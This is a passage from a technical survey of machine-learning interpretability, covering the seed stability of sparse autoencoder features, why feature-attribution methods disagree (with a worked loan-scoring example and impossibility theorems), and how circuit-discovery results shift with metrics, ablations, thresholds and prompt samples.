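| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% | 10% | 47% |
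| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2% |

Quadrupling the dictionary size made features more stable across seeds at layer 4 of GPT-2 but much less stable at layer 7 of Pythia. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a stability figure from one setup holds for another.

### Causal effects without stable latents

Researchers might learn the same things by intervening on latents even if the latents themselves change. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make this claim in *PHYSSAE* for small networks trained to solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. They trained three autoencoders of 512 latents on each network. After one-to-one matching between dictionaries, the average cosine similarity of matched latents was 0.35, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. For comparison, the nearest of 512 random directions in this 128-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity of about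 0.26.

They then removed the latent that best tracked a physical quantity and measured how much of the domain (the grid of positions and times) contained 80% of the resulting change. For the heat equation, this was 17%, compared with 70% when they removed a principal component instead. They report that this localisation was stable although the dictionaries were not, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary.

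Patil and colleagues' experiment does not support that conclusion. They compared localisation across networks with different seeds, using one dictionary for each network, so they did not test whether localisation holds when a dictionary is retrained with a different seed. They also compared the chosen latents with controls of similar activity and defined a negative difference as a success. The difference was positive for four of the six equations, which by their definition means the chosen latents had less localised effects than the controls. The idea is worth testing properly, by repeating the same intervention with each of the three dictionaries.

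### Ways to make dictionaries more stable

The simplest remedy is to change the type of autoencoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 81% of ReLU latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK at about the same sparsity. But ReLU reproduced less of the variance in the activations than TopK did (83% compared with 89%).

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal autoencoders in 2025. These require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which anchors different runs to the same data. The method was designed for image models and has been hard to transfer. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text, and Choi and colleagues could not get stable results in their own setup.

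Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. On Pythia-70M, the share of latents that recurred by the strict encoder-and-decoder rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. That share counts only live latents, and the penalty killed about 90% of them. In the setup they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived, so the number of recurring latents rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small unpenalised one to check.

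The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but these rates cover only latents with a valid label. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had a valid label, compared with only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If the unlabelled latents counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%.

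Pooling trains autoencoders in the ordinary way, then selects among their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Its score for predicting a concept from a single latent rose slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673, but its scores fell on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier detects. The main drawback is having to train several autoencoders instead of one, though a modest number is enough.

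Choi and colleagues changed how the autoencoder calculates its latents. An ordinary encoder computes them in one step, which is fast but inaccurate. Their method instead solves a small optimization problem for every activation x:

minimize ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

Here W is the dictionary, b is a constant, and a is the list of latent activities. After 30 steps, the method readjusts the sizes of the active latents without the sparsity penalty and then updates the dictionary. It also penalizes latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

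Across four models, the average decoder similarity between seeds was 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. On a measure of whether matched latents were active on the same inputs, the gain over the best existing method was larger, at 13.3%. For the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long as with TopK. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear whether the gains would justify the longer training on large ones.

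### Whether a more consistent dictionary is more correct

There is some evidence that consistency and correctness go together. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, similarity between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with similarity to the true dictionary. But they calculated this across easy and hard data sets as well as across methods, and almost any method will be both consistent and correct on easy data. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, few latents were stable, even though many had labels that scored well. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned that the labelling test doesn't detect.

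A dictionary can also recover the true features and still differ between runs. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but PW-MCC between runs was 0.77. The spare latents can duplicate or vary the true features differently in each run, which lowers the agreement between runs without making the features harder to find.

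Autoencoders can agree without being correct, and an analyst can easily cause this by using the same seed twice, even by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every autoencoder in the company's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another team find matching latents in neighbouring layers. Decoders frozen at the same random directions would also agree perfectly. Even with new seeds, autoencoders with too few active latents can reproduce the mixed features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in them.

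A worse dictionary can get a higher consistency score. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar latents, the similarity between seeds on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method.

Whether a remedy makes a dictionary more correct depends on how it achieves consistency. Choi and colleagues' method calculates the latents more accurately and recovered planted features almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial data sets, which is good reason to think its consistency reflects better features. Consistency is weaker evidence when a method mainly restricts which dictionaries training can reach, because its runs would agree more even if the restriction excluded the correct dictionary. Support for that method's features has to come from a test that the training did not target, such as an intervention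 on the network.

Keeping only the stable latents may also discard some that a researcher is looking for. In Song and colleagues' autoencoders, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A filter for stability would therefore mostly remove latents for rare things, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

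## Why attribution methods disagree about the same prediction

Two attribution methods can give conflicting scores for the same prediction even when both work perfectly. This is because they often calculate different things, whereas two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed are attempts at the same calculation.

### A conflict without an error

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the model

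f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁) + 0.2x₂

where x₁ is the applicant's bank balance, which stops counting above 1, and x₂ is last year's rise in income (both in thousands). An applicant at (3, 1) scores 1.2. Some methods also need a baseline b, an input to compare with, which here is (0, 0) and scores 0.

| Method | Score for feature j | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xⱼ, the slope at the input | 0 | 0.2 |
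| Input × gradient | xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ablation | Fall in f when xⱼ alone moves to its baseline value | 1 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(b + α(x − b)) dα | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | Change in f when xⱼ moves from its baseline value to its actual one, averaged over all orders of moving the features | 1 | 0.2 |
| LIME | Weight of xⱼ in the linear function that best fits f on altered copies of the input | Depends on the copies | 0.2 |

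The gradient gives weight only to x₂, while ablation and Integrated Gradients give x₁, the bank balance, five times as much weight as x₂. Both results are correct, because adding another thousand to the account would not change the score, but emptying it would lower the score by one point.

LIME can rank either x₁ or x₂ higher, depending on how it perturbs the input. If it switches features between their actual and baseline values, it gives x₁ a weight of 1. If it adds Gaussian noise, the weight of x₁ equals the share of noisy copies in which the balance falls below 1. That share is 2% for noise with a standard deviation of 1, 16% for 2 and 31% for 4, so x₁ overtakes x₂ when the standard deviation is large enough. Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline balance of 2, Integrated Gradients would give x₁ a score of 0.

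### The disagreement problem in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores were not comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when they gave different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs.

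Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-scoring features of two methods:

- feature agreement: the share of features that appear in both lists
- rank agreement: the share that also have the same position
- sign agreement: the share that appear in both lists with the same sign
- signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and sign

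The other two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, cover any features the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Feature agreement and rank agreement have very different chance levels. One of the data sets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Two random sets of five out of seven have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average and never less than 0.6, while random rankings have an average rank agreement of 0.14. Krishna and colleagues found higher values for feature agreement than for rank agreement, but this is not evidence that the methods agree about which features are most important.

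"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods on COMPAS defendant records, German credit applications, news texts and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), the gradient, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient with Integrated Gradients, but these two groups disagreed strongly with each other. On news texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.

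On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image parts matters, since the first pair scored whole regions and the second scored single pixels. But the two pairs also use different methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of part size from the effect of the methods.

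In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and input × gradient in 7%. Their usual reasons were the method's theory or recency, a better match with intuition, and the habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Intuition is a poor guide here because a correct explanation of a biased model should look wrong. One participant noticed that input × gradient gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data.

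Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know how to resolve them. Seven of the 14 had personal rules, five had no method, and two would measure which explanation was more faithful.

### Language models

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values on text classifiers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Excluding closely related methods, τ averaged 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. At 0.11, two methods rank about 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

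The same two methods can also agree closely on one network and hardly at all on another. For single sentences from film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 on the BiLSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT.

Some researchers had evaluated new methods by their correlation with established ones. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes the established method is right. They add that two good methods could correlate weakly, because a text may have a few decisive words and many equally good orders for the rest. This is a fair point about long texts, but it probably does not explain the τ of 0.05. In a twenty-word sentence, two methods that agreed on the top three words and ordered the others at random would still have a τ of about 0.28.

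Methods may also disagree because they have different biases, such as a tendency to give certain words or positions high scores regardless of how much the network relies on them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for such biases on BERT-based classifiers. If a method gives "the" a high score, the network may rely on "the", or the method may be biased towards function words.

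Long answers complicate attribution further because each new token depends on both the prompt and the tokens already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating scores for the model's own earlier tokens as explanations of the prompt's effect. If a model writes "Mary" twice, the second "Mary" may be attributed mostly to the first, which doesn't explain why the model chose that name initially.

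The same paper reports a technical failure of Integrated Gradients in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The method's scores should add up to the change in output between baseline and input. When the choice of subnetworks could change along the path from baseline to input, the sum was off by a large and unstable amount. Holding the choice fixed reduced the error substantially. In such a case, Integrated Gradients could disagree with another method because of a faulty calculation, unlike in the conflict over the loan.

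Researchers can also ask a language model to explain itself. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) did this for the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The models scored the attributes that mattered and stated which changes would reverse the decision. The two kinds of explanation agreed poorly for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 and better for Claude-4.6. But both are statements a model generates about itself rather than measurements of the network. They may also not be independent of each other, because in one description of the procedure, the changes started from the attribute with the highest score.

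### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple function g, here a linear one, to the same network f:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where x₀ is the input, ξ a random change to it, and ℓ a measure of how badly g matches f on the changed input. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in what they try to match:

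| Method | Where g has to match f | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely close to the input | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | In a cloud of Gaussian noise around the input | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | On the straight line from zero to the input | Slope |
| Input × gradient | On the last stretch of that line | Slope |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation | On copies with some features switched off, weighted differently by each method | Output |

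This explains the two groups that Krishna and colleagues found, since SmoothGrad approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks, and Integrated Gradients approaches input × gradient as the line gets shorter. Methods in the same group can still disagree. In the loan example, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient conflict because the function bends between the baseline and the input.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. No matter how well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance from f to the closest simple function. For example, the gradient explanation of the loan model is exact near a balance of 3 but overestimates the score of an applicant with an empty account by one point. The theorem does not guarantee that the neighbourhood with the large error matters in practice.

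Testing which explanation is more faithful does not resolve the disagreement, because the result also depends on the choice of neighbourhood, which determines how the input is perturbed. Han and colleagues perturbed the features that each method had scored lowest, expecting little change in the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

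*GRANITE* (2026) focuses on two other causes, interactions and correlated features. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each a score of 1, while Shapley values split the credit equally and give each 0.5. With correlated features, some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature using the others, so a model that uses only income may appear to use postcode because postcode helps to predict income. *GRANITE* explains separate regions of the data instead of averaging over all of it, which removed both kinds of disagreement on artificial data.

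### An impossibility theorem

A single prediction does not determine the scores of many features, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* points out, so researchers add requirements that a good method should meet. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study two of the most popular. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ add up to the difference from the baseline:

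Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from the baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever f is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a slightly higher balance would raise the loan score. Here are three possible ways for the score to depend on the balance, all with the same values at 0 and 3:

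| Contribution of x₁ to the score | Slope at x₁ = 3 | Integrated Gradients or SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁) | 0 | 1 |
| x₁/3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| x₁ up to 2, then 4 − x₁ | −1 | 1 |

A higher balance would leave the score unchanged in the first case, raise it in the second and lower it in the third. The attribution is 1 in all three cases, because under the two requirements it must equal the difference between the values at 3 and at 0.

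The theorem generalizes this to any two ways the output might respond to a feature near its current value. Any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone has a guaranteed hit rate no higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. The theorem requires that the baseline put some weight on values outside the range the user asks about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second requirement.

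Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range, using small networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

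The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It limits what a user can guarantee without knowing more about the network, but the scores may still be informative on many actual networks. It does not cover the gradient, which reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It also does not undermine the scores in the loan example as a measure of how much the applicant would lose with an empty account.

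*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that local post-hoc explanations become informative only if one can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. But not every kind of simplicity is enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for separate features can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead.

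Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five runs would be enough to detect it 92% of the time. If ten features change together, about 20,000 runs are needed.

### Averaging the methods

Averaging conflicting scores can produce a number that measures neither method's effect. In the loan example, the average of the gradient and Integrated Gradients is (0.5, 0.2). The balance score of 0.5 is neither the effect of a small increase, which is 0, nor the effect of losing the money, which is 1.

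The average also depends on arbitrary choices. Measuring the rise in income in hundreds instead of thousands would cut the gradient for x₂ to 0.02 and leave Integrated Gradients at 0.2, so the average would fall from 0.2 to 0.11 for the same model. Averaging ranks would avoid this, but the result would still depend on which methods the analyst included. For instance, adding SmoothGrad with a little noise would in effect count the gradient twice.

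Averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of one quantity. For example, KernelSHAP's scores vary with the random samples it draws, and the average of four independent runs has half the standard error of a single run. Averaging would not reduce an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by an unsuitable baseline.

### What agreement can still test

The other response is that the methods answer different questions, so their disagreement doesn't refute any of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes this view and holds that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of changing the input and a way of valuing sets of features. Schuster and Boge's requirement that the methods share a goal is a looser version of this condition.

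This defence is right about the loan example, but an analyst who can always find a different question after the fact will never count a conflict against any method. The defence is only convincing if the analyst states the question beforehand and checks the answer on the model. For example, if the gradient for the balance is 0, the score at a balance of 3.1 should be the same as at 3. The defence also fails for a question about what the network learned if the method's scores barely depend on the trained weights, as in the randomisation tests. Some questions may be of no use to anyone. Shapley values give each feature of x₁x₂ a score of 0.5, which is a correct average, but the user may only want to know what happens if one of them is missing.

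If two methods estimate the same quantity, a disagreement beyond sampling error means at least one calculation is wrong, and agreement mostly confirms the calculation. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and treats agreement as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that it is correct. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between them does little more than rule out sampling error. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP has a similar weakness. They agree exactly in all three versions of the loan model, but this provides no evidence about what a higher balance would do.

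Agreement between methods with different neighbourhoods can be more informative. Every method in the loan example gives x₂ a score of 0.2, because the model is linear in x₂. Such agreement suggests that a feature has much the same effect for small and large changes, although the function could still bend in between. The disagreement over x₁ is also informative, even though the methods measure different things, because it shows that the effect of the balance levels off somewhere between 0 and 3.

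*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks to make explanation methods agree, by adding the consensus between the methods to the training objective. If this training makes the network closer to linear, the methods may agree because they are all correct. But their agreement is no longer an independent check, and it applies to the new network, not to the one whose explanations conflicted.

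## How circuits change with the metric, the ablation and the data

Attribution methods can give different results for the same input because they measure different effects, and so can methods that score a network's internal connections. A circuit also depends on the prompts used and the threshold for including an edge. Some of the resulting variation is noise that more data would remove, and the rest arises because the analysts asked different questions.

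### From scores to a circuit

Most automated methods build and test a circuit in four steps:

1. Score every edge on each pair of clean and corrupt prompts.
2. Combine the scores across prompts, usually by taking the mean.
3. Keep the edges that score above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.
4. Ablate everything else and measure how well the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour.

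For one pair of prompts, the exact score S of an edge e is the output of the patched run minus that of the clean run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates it with a first-order Taylor approximation:

S ≈ (M_e(x_corr) − M_e(x)) · ∂Y/∂M_e

Here M_e is the edge's activation, Y is the output measure, and the gradient is taken at the clean prompt x. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that the formula assumes the two activations are close together.

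Suppose that moving an activation a fraction λ of the way to its corrupt value changes the output by 0.5λ − 0.3λ². The full patch changes the output by 0.2, but EAP estimates 0.5 because it uses only the slope at λ = 0. EAP-IG averages the slope from λ = 0 to λ = 1 and gets 0.2. A variant called clean-corrupted needs less compute because it averages only the slopes at the two ends, 0.5 and −0.1. It also gets 0.2 here because the curve is a parabola.

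*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP's scores with exact ones and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, but it doesn't follow, as the paper infers, that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, a slope of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) mean that the two sets of scores have about the same spread, and the slope is low because the scores agree poorly. The paper has better evidence for a few outlying edges, where the output followed a curve like the one above and EAP did overestimate the effect.

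ACDC patches each edge and usually measures the effect by KL divergence, as Sawant and Krejčí note. Because it removes edges as it goes, the order of the tests can affect the result. Suppose two heads in the same layer can each do a certain job alone. Corrupting the first makes no difference, so ACDC removes it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first head. EAP scores both heads in the intact network, so it may score both low and drop them.

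### How a threshold magnifies small differences

Here are invented average scores for four edges, from two samples of prompts:

| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.51 |

No score differs by more than 0.03, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.99. But with a threshold of 0.50, the first sample gives the circuit {A, B} and the second gives {A, C, D}. The circuits share one edge out of four, so their Jaccard index is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.30 or 0.70, the two samples would give identical circuits.

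Differences this small are easy to get by chance. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts is as large as its mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean, or 0.05 for an edge that scores 0.5.

Keeping a fixed number of edges does not solve the problem. If the analyst keeps the top two, the samples give {A, B} and {A, C}, with an index of 0.33. If many samples each return one of these two circuits, every comparison will give either 1 or 0.33. The borderline choice between B and C produces this two-peaked distribution, which can look like evidence of two separate mechanisms.

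The threshold often has no firm justification. Bayat Makou and colleagues had no reference circuit for their task in Pythia models, so they compared ACDC thresholds by four criteria: the circuit's size, its KL divergence from the full model, its accuracy, and the model's accuracy without the circuit. They discarded candidates that kept less than 80% of the model's accuracy or had a KL divergence of 0.5 or more. They also set an expected range of sizes, and a human reviewer picked one threshold per model from the remaining candidates. The procedure is careful, but another reviewer could reasonably have picked a different threshold.

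If the scores stay fixed and only the threshold moves, the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one, and their Jaccard index is the ratio of their sizes. Circuits can differ more when there are two thresholds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned graphs whose nodes are learned features, using nine combinations of node and edge thresholds for each graph. The resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are low partly because Parekh paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa, to stop the circuits from nesting.

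Parekh then kept only the edges that appeared under every combination. Patching the nodes of this consensus circuit moved the output towards another prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for other nodes of similar influence, so the circuit does contain parts that matter. But on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts, at least one single combination produced a better circuit, in that it retained more of the total influence.

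### What the ablation decides

Testing a finished circuit involves choices of its own. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the activation from another prompt |
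| Token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupt one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit with averages at specific token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges instead of nodes. Scores fell when they used activations from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Averaging over more prompts raised the scores.

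Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the test that best fits their claim is to ablate all other edges and distinguish between positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means that on a typical prompt the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This could happen if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. The circuit was further from the full model by this test than by the one that gave 87%.

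The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.4 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.7/4.1, or 90%. Dividing first gives 85% and 300%, which average to 193%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first, and a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

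The replacement value can also supply a wrong answer. In another published case, Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport out of three. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%. The circuit on its own also scored 0% in this second test, because activations from outside it were promoting the wrong sport. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute their claim.)

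The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as it does in the compiled network that counts "x" tokens. The network's attention head uses each token's position, and the edge from the input to this head carries only the positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the edge does not belong in the circuit. If the activation is replaced with zero instead, the edge belongs in the circuit because the head loses the position information it needs.

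*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, included this edge in its answer key. Methods that ablated with activations from other prompts left the edge out and were marked down for it. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the key, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The original paper reports that ACDC also fully recovers the circuits of the paper's toy models when it ablates with zeros. Each key was therefore correct for methods that used the same ablation as the key.

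The same applies to GPT-2 small. On the prompt about John and Mary, the model has to work out both that the next word is a name and which name it is. Replacing activations with zeros tests for the mechanisms behind both. Replacing them with their averages over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the model picks the name.

### How much the circuit depends on the prompts

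In their analysis of circuit discovery as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues first measured how much scores vary when computed without approximation. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt pair at a time, on the indirect object identification and Greater-Than tasks. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32.

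Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean, while that of its EAP score often exceeded the mean. The exact scores vary because an edge can matter much more to the network on one prompt than on another. The extra variation under EAP comes from the approximation.

To find out how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew prompts at random from the original data set, allowing repeats, ran EAP-IG on the new set, and did this 100 times. They also tried new data sets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. The third task in their results is subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits:

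| Task | Network | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
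| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If anything, the average of 0.561 overstates how stable the circuits are. The perfect score for GPT-2 small comes from a circuit with a single edge. On the five combinations that Méloux and colleagues also tested with paraphrasing, the bootstrap average is 0.43.

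They infer that circuits are more sensitive to the sample of prompts than to rewording. The comparison with new data sets makes this doubtful. An average over a bootstrap sample has about the same sampling error as an average over a new sample of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The circuits also differ in quality. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new data sets. The two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the size of the data sets.

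Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical one for that network and task. The circuits' sizes and the Jaccard index together determine how many edges they shared:

| Network and task | What differed from the median circuit | Sizes | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | Aggregation and replacement value | 28 and 10 | 0.086 | 3 |
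| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | Estimator and one other setting | 6 and 9 | 0.071 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Estimator | 20 and 5 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | Estimator | 7 and 117 | 0.042 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | Estimator | 7 and 448 | 0.016 | 7 |

The lowest index in the table is the least worrying, because the 448-edge circuit contains all seven edges of the median circuit. The two estimators differ only in how many other edges they include. The GPT-2 small result is a real conflict, because two versions of EAP-IG, one stepping between inputs and the other between activations, returned circuits that share only one edge.

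The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are a poor test of stability because an analyst would have to reject them as unfaithful even if every method had returned the same circuit. On indirect object identification they had between 3 and 12 edges, and each one's answer differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts.

### A better estimator and what it cannot fix

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much a single circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

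They blame part of the resampling variance on a flaw in EAP-IG. Let the input move from corrupt to clean in K equal steps, let a_k be an edge's activation at step k, and let g_k be the slope of the output with respect to that activation. EAP-IG scores the edge as

(a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

This gives every slope the same weight, even if the activation hardly moved during that step. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each slope by the actual movement:

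Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

A simple case has two branches whose outputs add up, and three steps:

| | Movement of the activation | Slopes | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | ⅓, 1, ⅓ | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Branch 2 | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Branch 1 changes most during the step when it has no effect on the output. EAP-IG doesn't account for this, so it ranks branch 1 above branch 2, even though branch 2 matters more. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such branches correctly. The proof only covers branches whose outputs are added together, but later layers of a transformer combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

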